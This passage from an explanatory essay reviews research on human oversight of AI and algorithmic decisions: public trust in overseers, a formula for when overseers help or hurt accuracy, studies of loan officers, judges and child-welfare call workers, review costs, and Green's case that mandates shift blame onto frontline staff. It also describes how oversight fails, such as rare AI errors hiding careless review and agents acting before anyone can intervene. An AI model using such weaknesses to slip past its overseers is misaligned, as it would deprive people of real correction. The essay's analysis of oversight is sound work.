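| Algorithm's accuracy from 80% to 90% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| Algorithm's accuracy from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost per application from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No information about how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| No possibility of appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |

(Effects on the probability that respondents chose the system, in percentage points.)

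Horvath and colleagues conclude that more human involvement increased acceptance in two of the three tasks, but only the visa result is solid. The 3-point effect in the first parking task is significant only at the 10 per cent level, so chance alone would produce an effect this large up to one time in ten. In the second parking task, respondents seemed to want some human involvement but not much. They may have worried about how officials would use a lot of discretion.

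Even the clearest effect is small. Giving a human three quarters of the visa decision made a difference of 4 points, compared with up to 18 for a more accurate algorithm. The effect on perceived fairness was smaller still, about a fifth of the effect of accuracy in the visa task and indistinguishable from zero in both parking tasks. The preference for human input in visa decisions also seems to have come mainly from people who would rather deal with an official than use an app. They approved of systems 47 per cent of the time when there was no human input and 54 per cent when there was the most. Knowing more about AI made no significant difference.

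Human involvement also did little to make up for a system's defects. If people wanted a human to catch mistakes, they should have valued human involvement more when the algorithm was right 80 per cent of the time than when it was right 99 per cent. In the visa task, the estimated difference was 2 points, with a standard error of 2. The true difference could plausibly be as large as 6 points, but even that is only a third of the effect of accuracy.

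Across the three tasks, Horvath and colleagues tested 66 combinations of human involvement with another feature. Only one was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, fewer than the three or so expected by chance. In that case, respondents minded a £100 parking permit less when a human made most of the decision. They may have thought it reasonable to pay for the official's time, but with so many comparisons, the result could easily be due to chance.

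The experiment cannot show whether a merely nominal human reassures people, because every system in it had an administrator. Even at the lowest level of human involvement, respondents read that an administrator processed the application, though the algorithm made 100 per cent of the decision. The estimates therefore measure only the effect of giving a human a larger share of the decision.

Having a share of a decision is also not quite the same as overseeing it. An overseer who can stop or overrule a system doesn't make 25 or 75 per cent of a decision, and respondents may have interpreted such figures differently. They also answered almost seven years ago, before most people had talked to an AI chatbot.

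### Overseers and appeals

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) tested a kind of oversight closer to what lawmakers intend, in which a human looks for an algorithm's mistakes and corrects them. The study showed 267 people a fictional process for approving either holiday or home loans. The process included or lacked each of three features: explanations, human oversight and a right to contest the decision. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure and of the information that applicants received.

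Explanations improved ratings of the information, and the right to contest improved ratings of the procedure. There was no evidence that human oversight improved either, though an experiment with 267 people could easily have missed an effect as small as those on permits. Further analysis suggested that oversight may have made the process seem less consistent and more open to bias. Participants also saw a conflict between involving a human and getting a timely decision.

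The earlier results that Yurrita and colleagues mention are also mixed. Nagtegaal found that public employees can see decisions about them as fairer when humans and algorithms are combined, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that people considered such combinations fairer than full automation.

Being able to challenge a decision seems to reassure people more reliably than human involvement does. In the permit experiment, removing the appeal reduced support for a system by two to four times as much as the most popular level of human involvement increased it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, found something similar for trust. They gave people in the UK descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits or bail assessments, run either by humans or with AI. Some descriptions of AI emphasised its efficiency, while others emphasised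 that people could not understand its decisions, challenge them, or easily stop using it.

Descriptions of efficient AI raised people's trust in government but lowered their sense of control. Descriptions that emphasised the problems sharply lowered both in all three areas. An appeal addresses only one of these problems, but these findings are still better evidence about trust than the studies of fairness and acceptance.

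Appeals may do better partly because they let the applicant act, whereas with oversight she has to rely on a stranger. She can also find out whether an appeal exists by trying to make one. But she can't tell in advance whether anyone will consider it properly, so a right to appeal can be a trust cue too. Participants in the loan experiment tended to give low ratings to their voice and their influence on the outcome even when they could appeal. Yurrita and colleagues also cite an experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of several appeal designs made an algorithmic decision seem fairer.

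### A human compared with what?

Patients may think better of AI-supported care when a doctor reviews it, and still prefer a doctor who doesn't use AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, asked 2,280 people in two preregistered studies to judge the same medical advice, labelled as coming from a human physician, AI or both. Participants considered the advice less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when the label mentioned AI, even if it also mentioned a physician.

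Naming a physician alongside the AI therefore did not eliminate the distrust of AI. This result doesn't contradict Aoki's, because people can trust AI more when given Aoki's assurance than they would without it, and still trust a combination of AI and human less than a human alone.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, made both comparisons in one experiment. Participants recruited through an online labour market read about predictive policing, school admissions or the assignment of refugees to municipalities. Each participant read about one of four procedures:

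- a human decided alone
- a human decided and used an algorithm's assessment as additional information
- a human decided but mostly just relied on the algorithm's assessment
- the algorithm decided alone

Participants rated the fairness of each procedure without knowing any outcomes. They rated a human who used the algorithm as additional information as the fairest, followed by a human alone and then the algorithm alone. Participants who thought a procedure was more accurate also tended to find it fairer, which partly explains the ranking.

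People sometimes judge a human working with AI more favourably than a human alone, and sometimes less. Fairness and reliability are different judgements, and people may accept the use of AI more readily from a school admissions officer than from their doctor. The comparison with a human alone matters for oversight mandates because few people will ever choose between an overseen system and an unsupervised one. If caseworkers at a benefits office start using AI, a claimant will probably compare the new arrangement with the old one. She could trust the office less than before, even though oversight makes her trust it more than she would trust full automation.

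### Why a human works as a trust cue

Patients at BetterTogether can't observe how trustworthy the hospital's treatment plans are, so they have to infer it. Schlicker and colleagues (2025) describe this process in their Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which they introduce in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*. In the model, cues connect a system's actual trustworthiness with the trustworthiness that a person perceives. How well the two match depends on four conditions:

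1. The cue is relevant, meaning that it really indicates how trustworthy the system is.
2. The cue is available to the person.
3. The person detects it.
4. The person uses it properly, by interpreting it correctly and giving it the right weight.

A reviewing doctor easily meets the second and third conditions, because the hospital can mention her in one sentence that anybody can understand. Whether she meets the first depends on how well she reviews, which a patient can't tell from that sentence. The doctors' catch rate would be highly relevant, so it would meet the first condition, but it may not meet the other two. The hospital may never have measured it, and a patient who saw it might not know whether 40 per cent was good.

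How people use the cue depends on what they already believe about humans and machines. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), some participants said they trusted information less when it had an AI label. One would trust a professional more because "he has learned factual information in school", whereas an AI system had also learned from unreliable online sources. Others trusted AI as much or more because it could draw on more research than one person could know. Trusting a professional's training makes sense when the professional writes the advice. It is less convincing as a reason to trust oversight, because a trained professional may still miss an error in a plausible plan, especially when she has many others to check.

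Human involvement can increase people's trust in a decision even when the human had no chance to oversee it. *In AI We Trust? Factors That Influence Trustworthiness of AI-infused Decision-Making Processes* (2019) compared decisions made by humans and by AI, with the AI trained either by people or by automated methods. Participants trusted the AI's decisions more if people had trained it, but who had trained it made no difference when a human made the decision. The study concludes that increasing trust requires a human somewhere in the process, either during training or at the time of the decision.

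A data scientist may well improve a credit-scoring system, so it can be reasonable to trust the system more because of her. But unlike someone who decides the case, she never sees the applicant's file and can't correct a wrong refusal. If participants gained about as much confidence from either person, they were probably responding to human involvement in general more than to a chance of correction. One participant wrote, "I trust the data scientists who created the algorithm to know what they're doing." Another pointed out that scientists could train a system to be unfair without outsiders being able to tell.

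Who the human is also matters. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) examined several characteristics that might affect how people see decision-makers. In its experiment with 223 participants, only the decision-maker's profile affected how able, benevolent and honest she seemed. The profile also affected how fair people considered the decision, because it changed their view of her ability and integrity. But a profile is easy to advertise, and BetterTogether could truthfully say that a consultant with twenty years' experience reviews each plan even if it gave her only ten seconds to do it.

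Some people distrust human involvement in decisions. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which black participants preferred red-light cameras to police officers when a picture suggested that black people were underrepresented in the local police. In a survey by Marcinkowski and colleagues, students considered an algorithm fairer and less biased than a university admissions committee. Similar distrust may explain why respondents in the permit experiment wanted less human involvement when officials had more discretion. People who expect prejudice or favouritism from officials have little reason to be reassured by a law that gives those officials the final decision.

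Trust in government has a similar influence. Pickering and colleagues found that it consistently predicted support for AI in public administration in both Japan and the UK. Whether people believe a government's assurance that humans oversee AI may depend on how much they already trust that government, rather than on how its overseers perform.

### Does trust follow the quality of oversight?

To find out whether trust in oversight is warranted, an experiment would have to vary both whether there is an overseer and how well she does her job. None of the experiments described above does this, and most vary only whether a human is involved, or how much. Their results could be the same whether people were sensibly responding to a real safeguard or were reassured by any human at all.

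Hermstrüwer and Langenbach come closest to testing whether people care how substantial the oversight is, because two of their procedures differ in how much the official relies on the algorithm. Participants rated an official who mostly relied on it as less fair than one who used it as additional information. So people care whether oversight is substantial, provided they are told, which counts against the view that any human involvement will satisfy them.

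But participants rated the official who mostly relied on the algorithm as much fairer than full automation, and about as fair as a human who decided alone. Some of that advantage may be deserved, since she did not always follow the algorithm. The rest could come from her presence alone, and the experiment can't separate the two. Trust may also respond differently from perceived fairness, which is what the experiment measured.

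The procedures also differ in how much the human contributes, not in whether that contribution helps. Participants saw no error rates, so they had to guess how accurate each procedure was. They tended to find procedures fairer when they believed them more accurate, so seeing error rates might have changed their minds.

A better experiment could divide people into four groups and describe a different hospital to each:

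| What people read | Treatment plans that are right, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI makes the plans and nobody reviews them | 900 |
| Doctors review the plans | Not stated |
| Doctors review the plans, correcting 40 and spoiling 18 | 922 |
| Doctors review the plans, correcting 40 and spoiling 45 | 895 |

If people trusted the last hospital less than the third, their trust would depend on the quality of oversight. If they still trusted the last hospital more than the first, even though its patients do slightly worse, better plans could not explain the extra trust. People might want to be heard or to have someone who is accountable, so the researchers would have to ask specifically how much they trust the plans to be accurate. Any difference that remained would be induced trust.

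The second group is the most important, because real patients are nearly always in its position. If people in this group trusted the hospital as much as the third group did, they would be assuming that oversight works well unless they heard otherwise. A hospital with poor oversight would then benefit from withholding its figures.

The experiment by Wuttke and colleagues suggests that bad news would lower trust, since trust in government fell sharply once people read about the problems with AI. But the researchers included those problems in the descriptions, and a government department has little reason to do the same. Even a successful version of the hospital experiment would show only that people respond to accurate figures when they get them.

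## Can human overseers catch an AI system's mistakes?

In laboratory experiments, when people can overrule an AI system that is more accurate than they are, they usually make its results worse. Overseers have done better in some other settings, including a child welfare hotline whose staff often resisted faulty risk scores.

### How good does an overseer have to be?

Suppose an AI system makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, and an overseer can reverse any of them. Three numbers determine how accurate the final decisions are:

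- *a* is the AI system's accuracy, the share of its outputs that are right.
- *h* is the overseer's catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that she corrects.
- *f* is her wrongful override rate, the share of right outputs that she changes to wrong ones.

The final decision is right if the AI was right and she left its output alone, or if the AI was wrong and she corrected it:

accuracy after oversight = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

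Subtracting *a*, the accuracy without her, leaves (1 − *a*)*h* − *af*. So oversight improves decisions only if (1 − *a*)*h* is greater than *af*, which means that she corrects more outputs than she spoils. This is harder than it sounds, because a good system produces far more right outputs than wrong ones, and she can spoil any of them. For an overseer who catches half of all errors, the limits are as follows:

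| AI accuracy | Errors in 1,000 decisions | Errors she corrects | Wrongful override rate at which she does as much harm as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 50 | 25 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 0.5% |

In the two-hospital example, the doctors caught 40 per cent of DocBot's errors, so the limit is 4.4 per cent. The harmful override rate of 5 per cent is above this limit, and the helpful rate of 2 per cent is below it.

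These limits count every mistake equally. If each of DocBot's errors were a dangerous overdose and each wrongful override meant only a needless blood test, a hospital might accept ten needless tests to prevent one overdose. The limit for a system that is right 99 per cent of the time would then rise from 0.5 to about 5 per cent. An institution can reasonably use this argument to defend an overseer who lowers accuracy, but it has to know which mistakes she prevents and which she causes.

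A high catch rate can also be misleading, because it leaves out the correct decisions that the overseer spoils. Suppose a doctor who is right 80 per cent of the time always substitutes her own judgement for DocBot's, which is right 90 per cent of the time. If her mistakes are independent of DocBot's, then in 1,000 cases she corrects 80 of its 100 errors, a rate the hospital could truthfully advertise. But she also spoils 180 of its 900 good plans, so accuracy falls from 90 to 80 per cent.

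She and DocBot disagree about 260 of the 1,000 patients, and DocBot is right in 180 of those cases. If she knew nothing else, she would do best to defer every time, and her review would add nothing. To be useful, she has to know which cases she judges better than DocBot does. Suppose she has spoken at length to 200 of the patients and so judges 98 per cent of them correctly, and she overrules DocBot only in that group. She gets 196 of those patients right where DocBot would have got 180, and the total number of correct judgements rises from 900 to 916.

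### What policymakers expect of overseers

Lawmakers mostly assume that overseers can catch an AI system's mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 enacted or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about the risk assessments that American courts and child welfare services use. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that an overseer must understand how the algorithm works, be able to disagree with it, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm.

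Green then compared these expectations with research on how people use algorithms. He concludes that the vast majority of the evidence suggests people cannot reliably perform any of the functions the policies assign to them. They follow inaccurate recommendations and discount accurate ones. Automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify a system's output. London police officers checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the true rate. American judges, by contrast, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants. The judges were also often harsher towards black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score.

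Green thinks overseers miss mistakes partly because of the job itself. Organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. He argues that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one.

His conclusion is about how reliably overseers correct mistakes, and he doesn't claim that they never do. Some of the evidence can also be read another way. A judge who detains a defendant against an algorithm's advice may be prejudiced or overcautious, but she may also have heard something in court that the algorithm did not take into account. A higher detention rate doesn't show which explanation is right.

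Under some of the guidance in Green's survey, decisions should count as solely automated if humans agree with an algorithm too often. This is sensible for a poor system but can backfire for a very good one. An AI system that is right 99 per cent of the time makes ten mistakes in 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. An overseer who reverses 50 of those decisions to show her independence must overturn at least 40 correct ones. More generally, an auditor who knows only how many decisions the overseer reversed and how many the system got wrong can tell that she reduced accuracy if the first number is more than twice the second.

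### People with AI, compared with AI alone

Green and Chen published experiments on risk scores in 2019. Green reports that algorithmic advice could make participants' predictions more accurate, but that participants were typically wrong about when to depart from the advice and showed racial bias in how they used it. In-Mind cites one of these experiments as evidence that oversight can introduce errors into outputs that were initially accurate or fair.

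*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, combining the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is roughly the arrangement that oversight laws are written for.

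Because the experiments used different measures, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' *g*, which gives the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A *g* of 0.5 means one average is half a standard deviation above the other.

| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
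| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, where the AI did better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where people did better alone | +0.46 |

People therefore made better decisions with AI, but adding a person did not, on average, improve on AI alone. An organisation can use the first row to show that its staff decide better with AI than they did before. That may well be true and is worth knowing, but it is evidence for using AI. The case for having an overseer depends on how the decisions people make with AI compare with those AI makes alone.

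How well people catch an AI's mistakes depends heavily on whether they are more accurate than the AI to begin with, as two tasks from the same research team show. In both, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so in every 100 answers they must have wrongly overruled the AI about four more times than they corrected it. For example, they might have corrected nine of its 27 errors but spoiled 13 of its 73 right answers. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors, or 63 per cent.

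Vaccaro and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it. If they are right, this would be a problem for oversight mandates, because the people best able to oversee a system would be those who least need its help.

Results varied widely around these averages, and the analysis could not explain most of the variation. The participants included doctors, students and online workers, and laboratory tasks may differ from overseers' work. Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. The results were better for creative tasks such as writing text or making images, but a decision about bail or a loan is a choice between fixed options.

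Similar results have come from tasks in which the AI is very accurate. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, which draws on a 2025 article by Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues about highly reliable systems, describes the same pattern in baggage screening, face matching and sports betting. In one study of lung cancer scans, experienced radiologists were right about 60 per cent of the time and the AI about 80 per cent, and radiologists using the AI were less accurate than the AI alone.

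In-Mind offers three explanations. People underestimate how accurate such systems are, even when they have seen the statistics, and they tend to trust human judgement over a machine's. People responsible for a decision also want to contribute something to it, and merely approving an output feels wrong to them. The law may strengthen this last motive, because a doctor whose employer has told her that she is the safeguard against DocBot's mistakes has a reason to find some.

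### Do overseers make decisions fairer?

An overseer who slightly lowered accuracy could still be worth having if she prevented discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in an experiment with 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

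The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to play applicants. Each applicant added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, as a test of how well they worked. Each also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300 through an investment, and chose how much of the 300 to return to the lender. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI system to predict who would work hard or repay. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" kind ignored both characteristics.

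In the summer of 2023, every professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some decided alone, and others saw grades from the generic or the fair system. They earned more if they picked applicants who solved more sums or repaid more. The researchers told those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the team's longer report, compares the professionals' choices with what they would have achieved by always following the AI:

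| Who chose the applicant | Lending: points repaid | Hiring: sums solved |
|---|---|---|
| Professional alone | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professional with generic AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Professional with fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Generic AI, if always followed | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Fair AI, if always followed | 114.9 | 61.2 |

The average applicant repaid 108 points and solved 61 sums, so professionals who decided alone did no better than if they had chosen at random. An AI system did not help them, because they largely ignored it. Even when it rated one applicant far above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

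The AI's lead is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers trained the systems on the same applicants that the professionals chose between and set none aside for testing. A real hiring tool has to assess new applicants. But the professionals' failure to beat chance does not depend on how good the AI was.

The results on discrimination are more worrying. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. With the generic system, their choices disadvantaged women and Italians. With the fair system, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias did not. The professionals followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. They followed the AI too rarely to benefit from its predictions, but often enough for its bias to affect their choices. Because they disagreed with the system so often, they probably passed on less of its bias than full automation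 would have. But they did not disagree selectively, so they weakened the effect of the fair system's advice just as much.

The AI Act relies partly on making overseers aware of a system's weaknesses, so the study's most important detail for the Act is that the overseers had been warned about discrimination and their awareness didn't protect the applicants. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Joint Research Centre team behind the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

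A related worry is "selective adherence", in which people follow algorithmic advice when it agrees with what they already believe and ignore it otherwise. If biased officials did this, the advice would make their prejudices look objective. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) examined selective adherence in public sector decisions, and Gaudeul and colleagues place that study among several that found reliance on AI to depend on people's prior beliefs.

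The Joint Research Centre's own results support this only in part. The professionals followed the generic system more often when it shared their preferences, but people would agree more often with an AI that shares their preferences even if it had no influence on them. The professionals' preferences also affected their choices as much without an AI system as with either one. In this experiment, the AI neither amplified nor reduced personal bias.

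Oversight can improve accuracy while making outcomes less equal. Suppose a credit-scoring system wrongly refuses 20 of 200 creditworthy Germans and 20 of 200 creditworthy Italians. A loan officer reviews the German refusals more carefully and corrects 15 of them, but only 5 of the Italian ones. She has corrected 20 mistakes and made no new ones, yet a creditworthy Italian is now three times as likely as a creditworthy German to be refused. A test of the system alone would find no difference between the groups, and a test of overall accuracy would show only that the officer had improved the decisions.

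### Call workers who resisted wrong scores

The best evidence that overseers can catch mistakes comes from the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its call workers have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016, and they need a supervisor's approval to leave the highest-risk cases uninvestigated.

Some time after the launch, the county found that a technical fault had corrupted some of the data used to calculate the scores. Database queries were returning zeros, so a family with a history of welfare involvement could look as if it had none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the one the workers had seen. This let them study how people respond to wrong scores without introducing errors deliberately.

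The workers' decisions changed markedly after the tool was introduced, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. There was also no sign that the tool had significantly widened or narrowed racial or socio-economic disparities. These findings are much better than the laboratory results would suggest.

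One likely reason is that the workers had the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* highlights this in its summary of the study. A worker who saw a low score beside a long history of referrals had good reason to doubt the score.

However, the study defines a wrong score as one that differs from what the model would have produced with the correct data, so the workers were catching faults in the data. A model can also be wrong when all its data are right, because a family's record does not always reflect whether its children are safe. Nothing in the file would expose such a mistake. The study does not show that workers could catch it, or that their decisions made children safer. Many of the faulty scores were also only slightly off.

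Even so, data faults are common in public administration, and they can affect many people before anyone notices. An official who can check the inputs offers real protection against them.

### Judges who did better than the algorithm

Bail decisions give another reason not to generalise from laboratory studies. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a randomised trial of a tool that assesses the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The judge made every final decision but received the tool's recommendation only in randomly selected cases, so the cases with and without a recommendation were otherwise comparable.

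The team, which includes the Harvard statistician Kosuke Imai, asked how often judges were right to impose cash bail, a sum that a defendant must pay to be released. Whether a decision was right depends on how the defendant would have behaved without cash bail. Nobody can observe this for defendants who had to pay, so the team developed a method for comparing judges, algorithms and the two together despite the missing data.

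The recommendations did not make the judges' decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the risk score, or with a large language model, would have made them worse. (Language models have improved a great deal since, so that part of the result may not hold for current ones.)

Human oversight improved on the AI alone in this trial, so a law that kept the court from automating bail would have prevented worse decisions. But the judges did equally well without the AI, so the trial supports having a judge and gives the court no reason to buy the tool. It also shows that the average pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found does not hold in every case. In their averages, people who outperform an AI system gain from working with it, but these judges did not.

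The result appears to conflict with the evidence that judges override algorithms in harmful ways. This may be partly because the studies measured different things. Green's sources mostly measured how many people judges detain and racial disparities, while the trial measured whether decisions matched the defendants' likely behaviour. A judge could be more accurate than the algorithm overall and still treat black defendants more harshly. Courts also differ, so a finding from one trial may not apply elsewhere.

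Researchers are now extending Imai's approach to a second trial, in Utah. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a method for using the Utah data to evaluate and improve the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used bail tool. The method accounts for what police officers wrote in the affidavits justifying each arrest. The paper also notes that a defendant may stay in jail for unrelated reasons, such as a possible deportation or a need for detoxification. Researchers who overlooked this could blame the judge or the algorithm for a detention that neither caused.

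### What successful overseers have

The overseers who did well had information besides the AI's output. Call workers had the family's records, and a judge can read the affidavit and hear the defendant. The recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had no extra information, because the researchers deliberately gave the AI and the humans the same facts about each applicant. Several said in interviews that their strength was judging an applicant's particular situation. That may be true in their normal jobs, but the experiment gave them no such situation to judge.

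Overseers don't strictly need extra information to improve on an AI's decisions. People who classified birds saw the same pictures as the AI and still improved on it, presumably because they were good at the task and made different mistakes. An overseer needs judgement that doesn't fail in the same cases as the AI's, and seeing the AI's output first can reduce that independence. Green reports that people work better with algorithms when they have to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion.

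An overseer also needs time. Research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggests that time pressure and complex tasks make people rely too much on automated advice. In experiments for a doctoral thesis by Zhang, lay users were especially prone to follow AI recommendations when decisions were hard and after they had used the AI repeatedly. This is a problem for oversight because a second opinion should be most valuable in hard cases, and overseers use the AI repeatedly as part of their job.

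Careful review also takes a lot of paid time. A doctor at BetterTogether can approve 1,000 plans in less than three hours if she spends ten seconds on each, but at ten minutes each she needs about 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. If she catches half of DocBot's errors at that pace, the hospital pays for a little over three hours of her time per error corrected when DocBot is right 90 per cent of the time, and 33 hours when it is right 99 per cent of the time. A manager who looks at these figures will be tempted to shorten the reviews.

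Feedback is the condition institutions most often neglect. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they never learned how well they or the AI had done, so they could not judge whether they had been right to disagree with it. They also wanted guidance on when to override it. In many jobs this feedback doesn't exist. A bank, for example, sees only whether the applicants it approved repay, so an overseer can learn whether she was wrong to overturn a refusal but not whether she was wrong to confirm one.

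The delegation experiment by Erlei and colleagues showed that feedback doesn't guarantee learning, either. People can also draw the wrong lesson from feedback. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people rely less on a system after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake. That helps if they become wary of that mistake, but if they become wary of all the system's outputs, they will also overrule more good ones.

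Whether overseers tend to rely on a system too much or too little may depend on the kind of decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have found automation bias mostly in diagnostic tasks, where a human could in principle discover the truth, such as a fault in an aircraft. Algorithm aversion appears mostly in forecasts of what people will do, where even the best system is often wrong. Hiring, lending and bail decisions all involve such forecasts. The division is not strict, as the radiologists show, but it suggests that the AI Act's warning about automation bias is incomplete for many of the uses the Act covers. The recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment needed a warning about algorithm aversion.

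### When mistakes are rare or fast

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* presents research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as AI systems become more reliable, organisations may find it increasingly difficult and costly to motivate human overseers. They say modern systems tend to fail rarely but unpredictably.

Suppose a manager judges an overseer by the results of 100 decisions. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, those decisions will almost certainly include errors, and the manager will catch an overseer who approved everything unread. If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, there is a 37 per cent chance that the 100 decisions contain no errors. A careful overseer and a careless one would then produce the same results, and the careless one would finish sooner. Paying overseers only for the errors they catch would often leave the careful one with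 nothing, and might encourage her to report errors that weren't there.

Rare errors also make it harder for anyone else to measure how well oversight works. To estimate an overseer's catch rate from 50 errors, an auditor would need about 500 decisions from the less accurate system and 5,000 from the more accurate one, and would have to establish the right answer for each one. Oversight of a very accurate system could therefore be useless for years without anyone being able to tell from the results.

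Most experiments on overseers involve systems that produce one output at a time and then wait, but AI agents can carry out a series of actions without waiting. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that uses agents, points out that they act quickly and across many systems, so a small mistake can spread before anyone notices. It distinguishes between auditing an agent's actions afterwards, monitoring it while it works, and steering it beforehand by setting its task and permissions, and finds that each is necessary and has limits. It argues that to oversee a system effectively, people must know what it can and cannot do, see enough of its actions, control its behaviour, and intervene in time.

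The accuracy model leaves out the last requirement, because it counts an error as corrected no matter when the overseer corrects it. Suppose a benefits office lets an AI agent collect a claimant's records, conclude that she has been overpaid and stop her payments. An official who reviews the case three weeks later may spot the mistake and restore the money. The correction will count towards the official's catch rate, but the claimant may already have missed her rent.

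## Can ineffective oversight leave the public worse off?

An overseer who never corrects anything leaves the decisions unchanged, but Green argues that she can still do harm, because her presence helps a flawed system get adopted and she gets the blame when it fails. If he is right, a mandate can leave people worse off even though it appears to add a safeguard.

### How a mandate could protect a bad system

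Green's argument has five steps:

1. A government wants to use an algorithm, and people have good reasons to object, such as its errors, its bias or its rigidity.
2. A law or a court permits the algorithm on condition that a human can overrule it.
3. The human cannot reliably correct its faults.
4. The algorithm goes on doing harm, but the objections to it have lost much of their force.
5. When the harm comes to light, the human closest to the decision takes the blame, and the people who chose the algorithm escape it.

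Green's best example of conditional permission is *State v. Loomis*. In that 2016 case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider COMPAS scores when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court also required a list of known concerns about the tool to accompany each score. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. He sees no point in having a score that may only inform sentences judges would have passed anyway. He adds that the court was unwilling to allow COMPAS without a judge's oversight, yet had little evidence for allowing it with that oversight.

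In the ruling, the judges pointed to human discretion to answer concerns about accuracy and due process, as Green describes. Without that discretion, they might still have allowed the tool for some other reason.

Agencies do the same when they defend their systems. Austria's public employment service has an algorithm that informs decisions about what help to give jobseekers. Green reports that the agency praised it as objective and precise, but described it as a mere "second opinion" when critics raised its limitations. Both claims can be true, because a tool can be more precise than the staff on average and still need checking. But the agency would have to explain how less precise staff would find the tool's mistakes.

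Allegheny County similarly claimed that its child welfare tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their discretion. De-Arteaga and colleagues later found workers resisting faulty scores, which gives the claim some support. An agency's claims about its overseers can therefore have some basis, but nobody could have known whether this one did from the county's statement alone.

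Green illustrates the transfer of blame with a case from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system all blamed the people who had used it. The police chief said on national television that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and blamed sloppy investigators. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief and the companies had put the system into use, and the chief himself estimated that it was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

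The chief's defence has some merit, because a tool that is usually wrong can still supply useful leads if detectives treat them only as leads. Green also accepts that these investigators could have been more thorough. But the worse the tool, the more it depends on detectives to catch its errors, and the department's leaders were responsible for finding out whether they could. Green thinks this objection would hold even if overseers were good at their job, because mandates would still let leaders and vendors be less accountable for their own choices.

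### Crumple zones and humanwashing

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a position like the Detroit detective's a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, a human operator with little control over an automated system bears the moral and legal responsibility when the system fails, which protects the system's reputation. This can happen without anyone planning it, because the operator was the last person to handle the decision and is the easiest to find.

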